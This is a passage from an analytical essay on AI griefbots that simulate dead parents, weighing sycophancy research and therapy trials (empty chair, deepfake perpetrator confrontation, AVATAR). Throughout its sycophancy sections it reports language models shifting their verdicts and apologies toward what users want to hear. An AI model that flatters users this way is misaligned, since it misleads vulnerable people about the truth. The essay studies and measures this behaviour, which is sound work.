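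Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) ran tests of this kind on six models in *SWAY*. In one, they added a sentence favouring one verdict or the other to 500 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, Mistral Large 3 blamed the poster about 3.3 times as often when the sentence favoured blame as when it favoured the opposite verdict, compared with about 1.3 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' answers generally shifted more as the user sounded more certain, and sentences phrased as commands shifted them most reliably. So the designer should also try something as blunt as "Just say you're sorry," which is closer to what the daughter typed.

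Bhalla and Gligorić also tested two remedies on yes-or-no debate questions. Telling the models not to be sycophantic had mixed results and made some of them worse. Having the models consider what they would answer if the user had leaned the other way worked better, bringing the shift close to zero in most of them without making them ignore real evidence. A simulation could do something similar by drafting replies to both versions of the daughter's message before sending one, though a yes-or-no answer is much easier to keep consistent than a conversation with someone who is crying.

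Designers who want more wordings can borrow from *SyPS* (2026), which presents each situation to a model in eight versions, including one that seeks validation and one that applies emotional pressure. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) is closer in design to the father's case. It gives the model a political persona, has the user signal a different identity or opinion, and tests which one prevails. But those personas are political types, so no relative can say what they would have thought.

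All these runs use one build of the simulation. In NYU Tandon's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine*, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich points out that combining data about a person from several sources involves arbitrary choices, and that repeating the process the next day might give an entirely different result. It is worth rebuilding the simulation from the same material two or three times and repeating the test before attributing a good or bad result to the model.

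### Repeating the test late in a conversation

Because a persona can fade over a long conversation, it needs testing late as well as at the start. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found such fading in seven models that played eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. Their method is easy to copy. They generated each long conversation once, cut it off at ten points, and asked the same test questions after each cut.

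For the father, the designer could write a long conversation in which his daughter reminisces and gradually becomes upset, and ask both versions of the question after each cut. The conversation shouldn't contain an apology, because that would make another more likely. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), which used two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, gives a reason to also test a version that includes whatever the software remembers from earlier sessions.

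The designer should look at the two rates as well as the difference between them, because a smaller difference isn't always an improvement. Suppose that, after 60 exchanges, the simulated father apologises in 96 of 100 runs when his daughter says she hopes he will, and in 81 when she doesn't say what she hopes for. The shift has fallen from 57 points to 15, but the simulation now apologises almost regardless of what she says.

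Asking the simulated father what sort of man he is isn't a sufficient test. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports that models can keep describing their character correctly when asked directly, even as their behaviour in open conversation drifts away from it. The father might call himself stubborn and then give in two messages later.

The same study compared ways of correcting drift in 1,200 conversations in which models played students with ADHD. Repeating the whole persona description reduced drift by 35 to 38%, and a short reminder reduced it by 22 to 27%. Having another model identify which behaviours had faded and write a specific instruction worked best, reducing drift by 87%. For the father, that instruction might be a note that he hasn't changed the subject in the last ten messages.

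### When some shift is right

A faithful simulation can show some shift, because real people also respond to what their listener hopes for. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that a simulation should match the range of responses a person might give in a given context, and how likely each one is. Suppose the real father would have apologised one time in twenty if she simply raised the subject and three times in twenty if she said what she was hoping for. A faithful simulation would then show a shift of ten percentage points, and one with no shift would be slightly wrong.

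When she says what she hopes for, she may also reveal something about him. If she writes "I'm hoping you'll say sorry, like you did to Mum", the second half is evidence about him, and the model should use it. The wordings in the test should therefore express only the wish.

The designer may be able to estimate how much the father himself would have shifted by looking in his record for times when his daughter told him that something mattered to her, and checking whether he changed his mind. If he usually did, some shift is in character, but if he became more stubborn, a faithful simulation might even apologise less when she presses for an apology.

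*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes the related point that comparing reworded prompts can't prove on its own that a reply is harmful, because someone still has to explain what is wrong with the reply, given the evidence. In the father's case, the problem is that a 57-point shift would only fit a man who usually kept quiet about the worst thing he had done but nearly always confessed once he heard that a confession was wanted, and the text about her imagination doesn't suggest such a man.

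### What a simulated apology proves

Suppose the daughter gets her apology and wonders whether it means he would really have said it. The answer depends on how often simulations of this kind apologise for fathers who wouldn't have. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(he would have | simulated apology) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is the probability before she asked, a is how often the simulation apologises if he would have, and b is how often it apologises if he wouldn't have.

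The numbers below are illustrative. With p at 10%, we can compare a persona that apologises almost regardless of what the father was like with one that is fairly good at distinguishing fathers who would have apologised from those who wouldn't.

| | Apologises almost always | Tells fathers apart |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises if he would have (a) | 97% | 80% |
| Apologises if he wouldn't have (b) | 93% | 20% |
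| Probability that he would have, after a simulated apology | 10.4% | 31% |
| Probability that he would have, after a simulated denial | 4.5% | 2.7% |

Of 1,000 such fathers, 100 would have apologised and 900 wouldn't. The persona that almost always apologises does so for 97 of the 100 and 837 of the 900, so only 97 of its 934 apologies, or 10.4%, are ones the father would have made. The daughter learns almost nothing from its apology, because the chance was already 10%. The better persona apologises for 80 of the 100 and 180 of the 900, so 80 of its 260 apologies, or about 31%, are ones the father would have made. Even when this much better persona apologises, her father probably wouldn't have.

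The better persona's rates would be hard to establish for a dead man. A developer could take rates from a study of living parents, but would then have to assume that this father was like them. Everything specific to him in the simulation comes from the persona file, so the daughter would learn nothing about him from the apology if she had already weighed that file and what is generally known about such men.

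She may well overestimate it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a simple model of advice to show that people who underestimate an AI's sycophancy give its agreement too much weight. If the daughter has the persona that almost always apologises but believes she has the better one, she will put the probability at 31% when it should be 10.4%. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models users as checking answers that surprise them and accepting those they expect. If she has come to expect an apology, she is likely to question a denial but accept an apology without checking it.

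Asking again doesn't help much either. If three independent witnesses, each as reliable as the better persona, all told her that he would have apologised, the probability would rise from 10% to about 88%. But three apologies from one simulation come from the same file and the same model, so the second and third add very little. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a perfectly logical person becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth if she treats answers selected to fit what she already thinks as fresh evidence.

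## What therapy shows when the client speaks for the absent person

An apology might still help the daughter even if she learns nothing about her father from it. For decades, therapists have had clients talk to absent people, without treating the replies as evidence of what those people would have said. In the best-known method, the empty-chair dialogue, the client speaks to someone they imagine in a chair, then often moves to that chair and answers as that person. The client makes up both sides of the conversation unless a therapist plays the offender.

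### How an empty-chair dialogue works

*Experiential therapies including Chairwork*, a review of trials by Ottingerová, Halamová and Szitás (2026), traces the technique to Jacob Moreno's psychodrama and then Gestalt therapy. Much of the research on unfinished business comes from emotion-focused therapy, which tries to change painful feelings by arousing them during the session. If the daughter saw an emotion-focused therapist, the dialogue might go roughly as follows, though real clients move back and forth between the steps.

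In SevenPonds' *Meaning-Focused Grief Therapy*, Robert Neimeyer gives a sample conversation in which he first helps a man picture his dead father. He asks what the father is wearing (the blue golf shirt, his favourite), how he is sitting and what his face is like. The man then speaks to his father directly instead of describing him to the therapist.

Clients often start with blame mixed with hurt. The daughter might say that he ruined her childhood and then made her out to be a liar. The therapist helps her separate the anger from the sadness, because they point to different needs. She is angry because he hit her when she needed protection, and sad because she needed comfort and couldn't run to him when she was frightened.

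Many people cut the feeling short at this point. She might shrug and say that her father is dead, so what's the use. *Emotion-focused therapy and forgiveness in the older population* (Corrêa d'Almeida and Cunha, 2026) describes how the therapist can then have her act out the part of herself that shuts the feeling down, so that she notices how she does it. Once she has expressed the feeling, she tells her father what she needed from him, and ideally comes to feel that she had a right to it.

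After that, the therapist may ask the daughter to sit in her father's chair and answer for him, as a girl did for her own father in the case report *Treating depression and alexithymia in a 15-year-old girl*. Speaking as him, she might say that his own father was worse, that he could never bear to think about it, or only that she always had a big imagination. Any of these answers could change how she sees him. If he can't face the subject even now, he may start to look weak to her, where he used to look powerful.

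The dialogue can end in several ways. The client may understand her father better and go on to forgive him, or she may hold him accountable, which means leaving the blame with him and no longer doubting that it belongs there. Corrêa d'Almeida and Cunha also describe letting go, in which the client works through the hurt without coming to feel any warmth towards the person who caused it. None of these endings requires an apology, so she can hold her father accountable even if the father in the chair still denies everything.

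### Trials of the empty chair

In *Resolving "Unfinished Business"*, Paivio and Greenberg (1995) randomly assigned 34 clients with unresolved feelings about someone important to them. Half had individual therapy built around the empty chair, and the rest joined a group that taught them about unfinished business. The therapy clients improved more on every measure, including general symptoms, distress in relationships and how far they had resolved the matter. They kept their gains four months and a year later. But some of the benefit may have come from extra attention, since by the review's figures the therapy clients had about ten hours alone with a therapist, while the others had about six hours of classes.

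Ottingerová and colleagues describe a second trial of similar design, with 46 clients who had suffered an emotional injury. The empty-chair clients again did better, with more forgiveness and fewer symptoms. Some of them let go of the hurt without forgiving the person who had caused it. This matters when designing a simulated father, because a very moving apology could push the daughter towards forgiving him when she would have been better off just letting go.

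Neither trial shows which part of the dialogue matters. Greenberg and Malcolm (2002), in *Resolving Unfinished Business*, looked for it in the sessions of 26 clients, some of whom had been maltreated as children. Clients who told the imagined person what they had needed, and whose view of that person shifted, had significantly better outcomes. These signs of resolution predicted outcomes better than the working alliance, which is how well client and therapist worked together. Researchers can't randomly assign clients to resolve something, so people who were recovering anyway may have found these steps easier. Still, both steps happen in the client, and either an imagined apology or an imagined excuse might help to change her view of the other person.

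A trial with 119 women who had lost their husbands in the Bosnian war comes closest to testing whether it helps to address the dead person directly. Over seven two-hour group sessions, some of the women spoke to an empty chair as if their husbands were sitting in it, while others talked about their husbands in a supportive group. Both groups improved, by 0.56 standard deviations with the chair and 0.34 without it. The women who used the chair improved more on traumatic grief (a difference of 0.37) and especially on avoidance of painful reminders (0.73). Some of the husbands had gone missing, but *Cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness for relatives of missing persons* cautions that the results may not apply to relatives of people who disappeared outside that war, partly because literacy was low among these women.

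The trial most relevant to the daughter gave 45 adults with a history of childhood maltreatment 16 to 20 weekly sessions of emotion-focused therapy for trauma. One group confronted the abuser in an empty chair. The other used a gentler version, going over the same material with the therapist and picturing the abuser only in their minds. Both groups improved substantially, with no significant difference between them, and maintained their gains at follow-ups 6 to 18 months later.

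However, 20% of people dropped out of the chair confrontation, compared with 7% for the gentler version. In a trial of 45 people, that difference comes down to two or three dropouts and could easily be chance, though Ottingerová and colleagues treat it as significant. Moving between chairs doesn't always make people more likely to drop out. In a trial with 95 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, 13.6% dropped out of a therapy that used chairs to stage a mock trial of the patient's beliefs, compared with 33.3% for a standard treatment in which patients relive the trauma aloud. People may find facing the abuser harder than moving between chairs.

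### How strong the evidence is

The review covers 22 randomised trials and concludes that they give chair work "robust empirical support", which seems too generous. By its own assessment, 14 trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low one. (It lists another eight as raising some concerns, which makes 24, so there is a counting error.) One low-risk trial treated binge eating and the other treated social anxiety; neither dealt with unfinished business. Common faults were missing outcome data and the lack of a plan registered in advance. In most trials, chair work was only one part of a longer therapy, so nobody can say how much it contributed.

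Chair work tends to work better than classes and support groups, but not better than other active treatments. For lingering anger at someone important, it did no better than cognitive restructuring, in which the client questions the beliefs that keep the anger going. Adding emotional work to cognitive behavioural therapy for anger made no significant difference, but with 20 participants the study could have detected only a very large one. Among 66 people with depression, a therapy that included chair work reduced symptoms about as much as a cognitive therapy did, and helped more with problems with other people. Among people who couldn't decide whether to leave a partner, those who had been undecided for more than a year did better with a structured decision exercise than with chair work.

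So people can deal with unfinished business without even an imagined reply from the absent person. A cognitive therapist might ask the daughter why she thinks she needs her father's admission before she can trust her own memory.

When the other person is alive, they can also take part in the therapy. One trial compared emotion-focused therapy with family therapy, in which the parents came to the sessions, for 32 young adults with unresolved anger at their parents. Both reduced the anger, but only family therapy made the young adults less inclined to keep their distance from people they were close to. That result is important for anyone who is thinking of simulating a living parent and can safely talk to the real one.

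### Imagined conversations in grief treatment

Prolonged grief disorder is the diagnosis for intense grief that remains disabling well beyond the usual course. The best-tested treatment for it includes an imaginal conversation, in which the client talks with the person who died and speaks for both of them. *Practice-Focused Training in Prolonged Grief Disorder Therapy* (Gorscak and Gordon, 2022) places this conversation in session 11 of 16. By then, the client has kept a record of her grief, set goals for her own future and brought someone close to her to a session. She has also told the story of the death repeatedly and gone back to places she was avoiding. In the same session, she and the therapist begin to discuss ending the treatment. Someone who opens a griefbot in the first weeks after a funeral starts with the step that this treatment leaves until late.

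Across three trials with a total of 641 people, the treatment did better than established treatments for depression. Wellbery notes in *Tips from Other Journals* that only about half of the patients improved in the first trial, published in 2005. In the second, with 151 older adults, about 70% improved, compared with 32% of those who had interpersonal therapy, and MDedge reports that the benefit lasted at least six months. According to NEJM Journal Watch, patients in that trial counted as improved if a clinician rated their grief as at least "much improved". These results are good, but they come from the whole treatment, and one imagined conversation in sixteen sessions can't account for much of the improvement.

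Trials of the empty chair and trials of grief treatment also overlap very little. Gamoneda, Caperos and colleagues (2026) note in *Emotion-focused therapy in the treatment of prolonged grief disorder* that nobody has yet run a randomised trial of emotion-focused therapy for the disorder. They plan one with 128 people.

### When the imagined person is kinder than the real one

In the SevenPonds interview, Neimeyer explains that he invites clients to picture the dead person healed, and that they imagine the dead person accepting the invitation. This gives clients permission to imagine someone better than the person they knew. The daughter could picture her father without whatever made him hit her, and that father might well say sorry.

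The reply in such a conversation needn't be gentle. One of Neimeyer's clients had lost her daughter to suicide and couldn't stop asking why. When she moved to her daughter's chair, she slouched like a teenager, pointed a finger and said, "Mom this is so not about you." Still speaking as her daughter, she explained that other things and people had come to matter more as she grew up. Neimeyer prompted the "daughter" to say more that would help her mother understand, and the client found words she hadn't been able to find before, which he says freed her.

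The answer was rude but comforting, since it lifted the blame from her. If a simulation had written it, a grader might have had to mark it as invented. Neimeyer doesn't check such answers against a record. His aim, as he says of fathers and sons, is for the client to make peace with the parent they carry in their head. His client had an advantage over a language model, though, because she had raised the girl.

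In one published case, the imagined person even apologises. *Restorative Retelling for Processing Psychedelic Experiences* (González, Aixalà, Neimeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a 29-year-old woman who was four when her mother killed herself. Her family had always told her the death was an accident. As part of a pilot study, she had weekly therapy and three sessions with ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. In the third session, she saw her mother, who "begged me for forgiveness" and accepted responsibility for how things had turned out. A few days later, a psychologist had her retell the experience in detail and asked what it meant to her.

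Her score on a standard grief questionnaire, where 30 or more indicates complicated grief, fell from 51 at the start of the study to 34 before the third session, and then to 7 after she had retold it. Her symptoms of depression also fell.

This is the best evidence that an apology from a dead parent can help, and it makes a blanket rule against such apologies harder to defend. But it is a single case with no follow-up, and more than a third of the improvement came before the apology. The same session also included an imagined funeral, after her family had kept her from the real one, and a new sympathy for her relatives. Either could have mattered as much as the apology. González and colleagues also can't separate the drug's effect from that of the retelling. The woman knew the scenes might have come from her own mind, and said that one of them, in which she lay dying as her mother, might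 be "just my projection".

### Who should not do this work

Therapists don't offer imagined conversations to everyone. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites advice against them for people with severe traumatic stress or symptoms of delusion, and for people whose religion rules out a symbolic conversation with the dead. Gorscak and Gordon have clinicians check whether psychosis, bipolar disorder, a substance use disorder or an imminent risk of suicide needs attention before the grief treatment starts.

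Corrêa d’Almeida and Cunha are stricter in a trial they plan with people over 65, excluding anyone with a history of domestic violence or abuse and anyone who has lost a close relative in the past two years. Researchers often exclude people to keep a trial simple, so these exclusions don't mean the method would harm them. Therapists in the abuse trials worked with people very much like the daughter, but they assessed them first and saw them every week. The daughter may have severe traumatic stress, and if she sets up the simulation alone, nobody will have assessed her for it.

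Even people who benefit can find the work painful. Patients in *Chairwork in schema therapy for patients with borderline personality disorder* valued it but found it difficult to begin. They said a short preparation and time to talk afterwards helped. A simulation's designer could add an opening questionnaire and a closing conversation, but a questionnaire can't detect visible signs of distress, such as someone going pale. Scientific American reports that Neimeyer is also concerned that the 7 to 10% of bereaved people who are constantly insecure about relationships may be the most likely to use a griefbot compulsively.

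### What a chatbot changes

Hatherley and colleagues make the most developed case for using simulations in grief therapy. They argue that a simulation would extend what therapists already do. A client might first write a letter to the dead person, then try the empty chair, and later talk to a simulation, with each stage more vivid than the last. They don't think current systems are ready, and they say nobody has shown the approach to be safe or effective. They also concede that a simulation fundamentally changes who writes the reply.

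When the daughter answers from her father's chair, the words come from her own picture of him. If the father she voices softens, her picture of him has probably changed, and such a change was associated with better outcomes in Greenberg and Malcolm's study. A chatbot can produce a softened father in the first minute, before anything has changed for her. She could read his apology and cry, and her view of him could still be the same the next morning.

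Saying the words oneself may matter too. In *Qualitative study on the virtual reality-based empty-chair technique*, middle-aged South Korean men spoke to virtual versions of their younger selves. One had always blamed himself for his childhood hardships. He said that telling himself he had done nothing wrong, "instead of hearing it from someone else," brought up emotions he had never felt before. This is only one man's account, and he was comforting himself, not answering as a parent.

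The argument from authorship has limits. Someone who has had the same quarrel with her father in her head for thirty years may be unable to imagine him saying anything new. The journalist who simulated his father for Scientific American got a line he hadn't thought of, and it made him more sympathetic. Hatherley and colleagues expect that a simulation's surprises could help some patients and destabilise others. Christi Angel, a practising Christian, was very distressed when a simulation of her dead partner told her he was "in hell".

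Clients in therapy don't come up with every word themselves, either. Neimeyer once suggested the line "I do love you" to a woman grieving a terminated pregnancy, who was speaking to the daughter she would have had. She repeated it, hesitated, and added that love should have been enough, but she'd had needs of her own. His suggestion helped her say this. But the line was for her own side of the conversation, and she had to say it aloud and find out whether it was true.

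A designer can preserve some of this. Writing the persona file is a kind of authorship, and Hatherley and colleagues compare it to drawing the dead person or making a scrapbook, since the builder has to decide which contradictions to keep. The software could also have the daughter write her father's part, asking her what he is wearing, what she wants to tell him and what he says back. Neimeyer's clients already do this on paper, changing the colour of the ink when they change voices. This product would be much less impressive but much closer to what the trials tested.

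Researchers could test how much authorship matters by giving two groups of clients the same therapist and the same number of sessions. One group would write the absent person's replies, and the other would get them from a model. If the second group had resolved as much as the first a year later, the objection from authorship would be much weaker.

The therapist is harder to replace. In the empty-chair dialogue, the therapist notices when the daughter is forgiving her father to avoid being angry with him, and can stop the dialogue if she is overwhelmed. Gamoneda and colleagues require the therapists in their trial, who are already accredited, to take 16 more hours of training and then attend weekly supervision for 3 to 12 months. A model playing the father has to stay in character, so it would struggle to watch how she is coping. A second model could watch her instead, but no trial has tested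 this.

It isn't clear how much of this skill is necessary. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy (iCBT) for Spanish-Speaking Adults with Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)* describes an online programme that includes an imaginary conversation with the dead person. The trial by Gamoneda and colleagues should also help answer the question, because its control group will do self-help exercises based on the same therapy. If that group does nearly as well as the clients who see a therapist, it will be harder to object to people doing such exercises alone.

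Hatherley and colleagues rely heavily on the therapist to keep simulations safe. In their main example, a therapist recommends that a young man, Eric, make a simulation of his dead mother, talk to it over the coming week and keep a journal to bring to the next session. That is much better than no supervision, but Eric would still be alone with the simulation when it said something terrible or wonderful.

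A chatbot is also available every night, whereas the therapy in the abuse trial ended after 20 sessions at most, and the grief treatment ends after 16. Frequent conversation with the dead isn't necessarily a bad sign. Neimeyer prefers clients to end with "see you later", and the mother who had answered as her daughter went on asking the daughter questions in the shower and the kitchen. She didn't need a subscription to do this, and no company had a reason to keep her doing it. Hatherley and colleagues suggest using a simulation early in grief and gradually phasing it out. A designer could plan that phase-out from the start.

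They also argue that an imagined conversation has to feel real to do any good, so a convincing simulation isn't simply deceptive. The Bosnian trial gives this some support because speaking to the husbands worked better than speaking about them. But in the abuse trial, picturing the abuser worked about as well as confronting him in a chair. A cloned voice would make the father more present than either method does, which could be a reason to leave it out for someone he used to hit.

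In therapy, everyone in the room agrees that the conversation is a fiction. Most griefbot users would say the same of their conversations. "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica," said Joshua Barbeau, who simulated his dead fiancée. Hatherley and colleagues compare the simulation to an actor improvising from a character sketch, but they acknowledge that users can stop seeing it as fiction. While Rebecca Nolan was building a bot of her father, she learned that her mother was dying. Part of her thought that if the bot worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well.

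The daughter might never believe that she is talking to her father and still make the smaller mistake of believing that she has learned what he would have said. An empty chair gives her no reason to believe this, because she speaks his answers herself. But she built the simulation from his real messages so that it would answer as he would. If it apologizes, she has an obvious reason to treat the apology as evidence about him.

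## What therapy shows when someone else supplies the reply

In some treatments, a therapist or sometimes a stranger speaks for the abuser, the relative or the hostile voice, and the client has to respond to words she didn't choose. These treatments resemble using a griefbot more than the empty chair does. The evidence for the treatment most like what the daughter wants comes from two patients, but a related treatment for people who hear voices has much better evidence.

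### An abuser who takes the blame

A deepfake is a fabricated video that makes a real person appear to say or do something. *Initial development of perpetrator confrontation using deepfake technology* (van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues, 2022) describes how two Dutch patients talked to deepfakes of men who had sexually abused them. Jill, 36, wanted to confront the boss who assaulted her at her after-school job when she was 15. Meg, 48, wanted to confront the leader of a group of older boys who abused her as a child and forced her to abuse other children.

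Both women had already completed an eight-day programme with sixteen sessions of trauma therapy. Neither met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) when it ended. Six months later both still blamed themselves, and Meg had relapsed.

Each woman sent in a photograph of the man and, some weeks ahead, prepared at home with a list of questions loosely based on real meetings between victims and offenders. The questions included what she wanted to tell him about the effect on her life and what she wanted to ask him about choosing her. The researchers told both women that they could say anything and stop at any time.

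The single session lasted 90 minutes. The woman sat at a laptop on a Zoom call, and a psychologist in another room answered as the abuser. Software moved the mouth in the photograph in time with the psychologist's speech but left his voice unchanged. A second psychologist was there for her to consult.

The psychologist playing the abuser didn't know what she would ask. He had instructions to be empathic, reduce her self-blame and help her forgive herself, and a manual of standard messages. In these, the abuser says that he hadn't realised what he did or how much it would affect her, and that he is to blame, not her. Nobody chose these lines to predict what either man would say.

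Jill asked why he had assaulted her when he knew her friend was dying. He answered that he had been selfish and that it wasn't her fault. She told him she would never forgive him, and that she wanted to hand him her burden as a brick, so that he would feel it every day. He agreed that he should be the one to suffer. Meg got angrier the more he explained. When he said he felt very bad about it every day, she told him his self-pity annoyed her, because she had suffered more. She said she hoped he would drop dead, then slammed the laptop shut.

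An offender who accepted all the blame didn't bring about a reconciliation. Both women mostly valued what they had done themselves. Jill said she came to feel in control and to pity her abuser, and Meg said she had stood up for herself for the first time. The apology may have mattered less than having someone to say these things to, but the abuser was contrite in both sessions, so we can't compare them with a session without an apology.

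| Measure and range | Jill before | Jill after | Meg before | Meg after | Normal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-blame | 4.50 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 1.20 | below 1.00 |
| Self-forgiveness (6–42) | 23 | 29 | 23 | 32 | above 29 |
| PTSD symptoms (0–80) | 11 | 4 | 47 | 16 | below 33 |
| Strength relative to the abuser (11–110) | 59 | 95 | 52 | 94 | above 65 |
| Positive emotions (10–50) | 27 | 41 | 33 | 40 | above 33 |
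| Negative emotions (10–50) | 21 | 8 | 27 | 18 | below 17 |

The women filled in the first three questionnaires a week before and a week after the session, and the others immediately before and after it. Every score moved in the right direction, some of them a long way. (Jill's final score for negative emotions must be a mistake, since the scale starts at 10.)

But this evidence is very weak. Without a comparison group, the researchers can't separate the effect of the abuser's answers from the effects of the weeks of preparation, the attention or the hope of getting better. Jill's PTSD symptoms were already far below the threshold. Meg's fell from well above it to well below it, but she had improved just as clearly after the eight-day programme and then relapsed within six months, so one week of follow-up can't show that the improvement lasted.

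Two of the six researchers also co-founded 3DUniversum, the company that made the software and hosted the sessions. The article originally declared no conflict of interest, which van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues (2023) corrected six months later in *Corrigendum*. The undeclared interest is a reason to wait for someone else to repeat the work, though it doesn't make the scores false.

Trauma therapists disagree about whether to use deepfake therapy. Psychotherapy Networker's *Is Deepfake Therapy Out of Control?* (2025) quotes Janina Fisher, a well-known trauma specialist, who calls it "the worst idea I've heard in my 44 years in the field". She thinks treatment should address the effects of the trauma rather than the event itself, and she worries that patients will drop out. Matthias Barker, who treats survivors of childhood abuse, thinks it would probably work much as a flight simulator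 does for people who panic on planes. Neither Jill nor Meg dropped out, but their cases don't settle the disagreement, because they were only two volunteers and both had already completed an intensive course of exposure therapy.

The sessions suggest that a simulation needs very little realism to affect someone. In Voxweb's *Professor lets victims talk to a deepfake to process their trauma* (2023), van Minnen recalls that patients were fairly relaxed when they saw only the photograph, but froze as soon as it moved. The head hardly moved, and the voice belonged to a stranger. A developer who wants the daughter to feel that her father is present may not need to clone his voice.

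### What Meg learned from an invented answer

Meg asked the abuser whether he had planned it and picked her. He said no, it could have been any child. The psychologist had no way of knowing this. Afterwards Meg said the session had made her realise that she "was just a random victim" and that it could have been anyone else.

That belief is kind to Meg, and it may be true. But she seems to have accepted what the figure told her about the real man's motives even though she knew it was fake. Van Minnen told Voxweb that someone had raised the danger of patients becoming less careful around an offender who is still a threat. She thought the risk was small because patients know very well that they have been talking to a deepfake, but Meg's remark makes that less reassuring.

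Hoek, Metselaar and colleagues (2024), in *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?*, raise the same danger, asking whether victims might regain misplaced trust in the person who hurt them. Jill's abuser still worked in her neighbourhood. After the session she went to the shop where the abuse had happened, which she had avoided for years, and found she was no longer afraid. This was a real gain, but a psychologist had expressed the remorse in the session, and nobody had found out whether the abuser himself was sorry. Van Minnen and colleagues themselves recommend guiding patients after the session, especially those who plan to meet the real offender.

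The daughter's father is dead and can't hurt her again. For someone who simulates a violent former partner, a convincing apology could be dangerous.

### A later trial that may withhold the apology

The same group has since designed a larger study. Onderzoek met Mensen's *Restorative Deepfake Intervention Netherlands (REDEFINE)* (2025), an entry in a Dutch register of medical research, describes a trial with ten people aged 18 to 27. All will have PTSD or partial PTSD after sexual violence and will have had at least eight sessions of trauma therapy. Each will answer daily questions for a randomly assigned 10, 15 or 20 days before the session and for ten days after it. If people improve soon after the session, however long they waited, the session is the more likely cause.

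The abuser's lines have changed too. In 2023 van Minnen told Voxweb that the most important things were for the perpetrator to apologise and for the victim to explain what the abuse had done to her. In the new trial, the perpetrator's replies have to be "both truthful and helpful", and he won't apologise if the real man would not have been inclined to. He may still say things like "I hear what you're saying" or "it wasn't your fault", depending on what the victim wants from the conversation.

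This is the closest thing in therapy to a rule for the simulated father, but it is harder to apply than it looks. In a preparatory session, the victim tells the therapist what the offender was like, much as the daughter describes her father for the model on her page. Telling her that it wasn't her fault would be truthful, but a man who would never apologise probably wouldn't say that either.

ter Heide, Bicanic and colleagues, in *Deepfake perpetrator conversation for adults with sexual abuse-related posttraumatic stress disorder*, explain that they developed the procedure from interviews with 15 experts and patient representatives, then piloted and revised it. It now takes half a day, with a preparatory session, the conversation and a debriefing, and needs two therapists. They have yet to report results. If some of the ten offenders apologise and others don't, the trial may offer a hint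 about how much the apology matters, though with so few people it could be no more than that. 3DUniversum is again a partner, according to University of Amsterdam's *Achmea grant for deepfake therapy* (2023).

Behaviorist Book Club's *Virtual rescripting after loss using deepfake technology in prolonged grief treatment* summarises a similar study, in which Petkovski and colleagues plan to give nine people with prolonged grief disorder three guided sessions, one of them with a deepfake. They will measure grief, unfinished business, guilt and regret. This trial has no results yet either.

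### A figure that resists before it yields

In the 2022 sessions, the abuser accepted the blame from his first reply onward. AVATAR therapy, a treatment for people with psychosis who hear hostile voices, takes weeks to reach that point. Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues ran the first large trial of the therapy and reported it in *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* (2018).

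The patient first designs a face and a voice on a computer to match the voice he most wants to influence. He then talks to this figure on a screen while the therapist, in another room, speaks both as the figure and as herself. In roughly the first three of six weekly sessions, the figure repeats word for word what the voice says to him, including its threats and insults. The therapist encourages him to answer back, for instance by saying that he won't put up with this any more. In the later sessions, the figure gradually backs down and acknowledges his strengths. He spends only 10 to 15 minutes of each 50-minute session talking to it, and takes home a recording.

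Craig and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people to this treatment or to the same amount of supportive counselling. The participants had been ill for 20 years on average and still heard voices despite medication. On a 44-point scale of severity, the AVATAR group fell from 29.6 to 22.8 after 12 weeks, and the counselling group from 30.5 to 27.5. At 24 weeks the AVATAR group had kept its improvement, at 22.2, but the counselling group had improved further, to 25.2.

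Garety, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis*, then tested two versions of the therapy in a trial of 345 people. The brief version had six sessions. The extended one had twelve, and in its second half the therapist connected the voice with the patient's history, including any abuse or bullying. A third group received only their usual care.

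| Trial and measure | Advantage at the end of treatment | Advantage 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Craig and colleagues, severity (0–44), against counselling | 3.8 points | 1.6 points, could be chance |
| Garety and colleagues, brief version, distress (0–20), against usual care | 1.1 points | 0.6 points, could be chance |
| Garety and colleagues, extended version, distress (0–20), against usual care | 1.6 points | 1.1 points, could be chance |
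| Garety and colleagues, extended version, frequency of voices (0–12), against usual care | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

The treatment works, but its advantage over other care mostly shrinks within three months. People who had the extended version continued to hear their voices less often. *AVATAR therapy for medication-resistant auditory hallucination in patients with psychosis* combines six trials with 675 people and reports an average advantage of about 3 points on the severity scale.

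The independent safety committee for Garety and colleagues' study attributed no serious harm to the therapy, but it couldn't rule out a connection in six cases, most of them hospital admissions. About 82% of patients completed the brief version, but only 58% completed the extended one. The researchers suspect that the work on past trauma put some people off. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, has recommended AVATAR therapy for use while researchers collect more evidence.

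In AVATAR therapy, a therapist would say "You always had a big imagination" to the daughter in her father's voice, help her practise her answer, and let him concede something only weeks later. A sycophantic chatbot apologises in its first message, so she never has to answer him back. One that imitates him very faithfully could repeat the remark every night, with nobody to help her reply or judge when he should soften. Neither chatbot would build her ability to stand up to him, as the therapy tries to do.

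It is uncertain how much the resistance contributes. Neither trial compared the usual order with one in which the figure gives in at once, and Jill and Meg were both able to be angry with a man who agreed with nearly everything they said. Craig and colleagues also can't be sure that the treatment works better than a similar one without the technology.

Another reason for caution in applying this to the father is that nothing a simulated father concedes can change what the real one thought. The therapy patient, by contrast, hears the voice outside the sessions, so he can tell the therapist whether the figure sounds right and whether the voice has changed since last week. If the voice becomes less hostile, the figure's concessions have in a way come true.

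### Changing the ending of a memory

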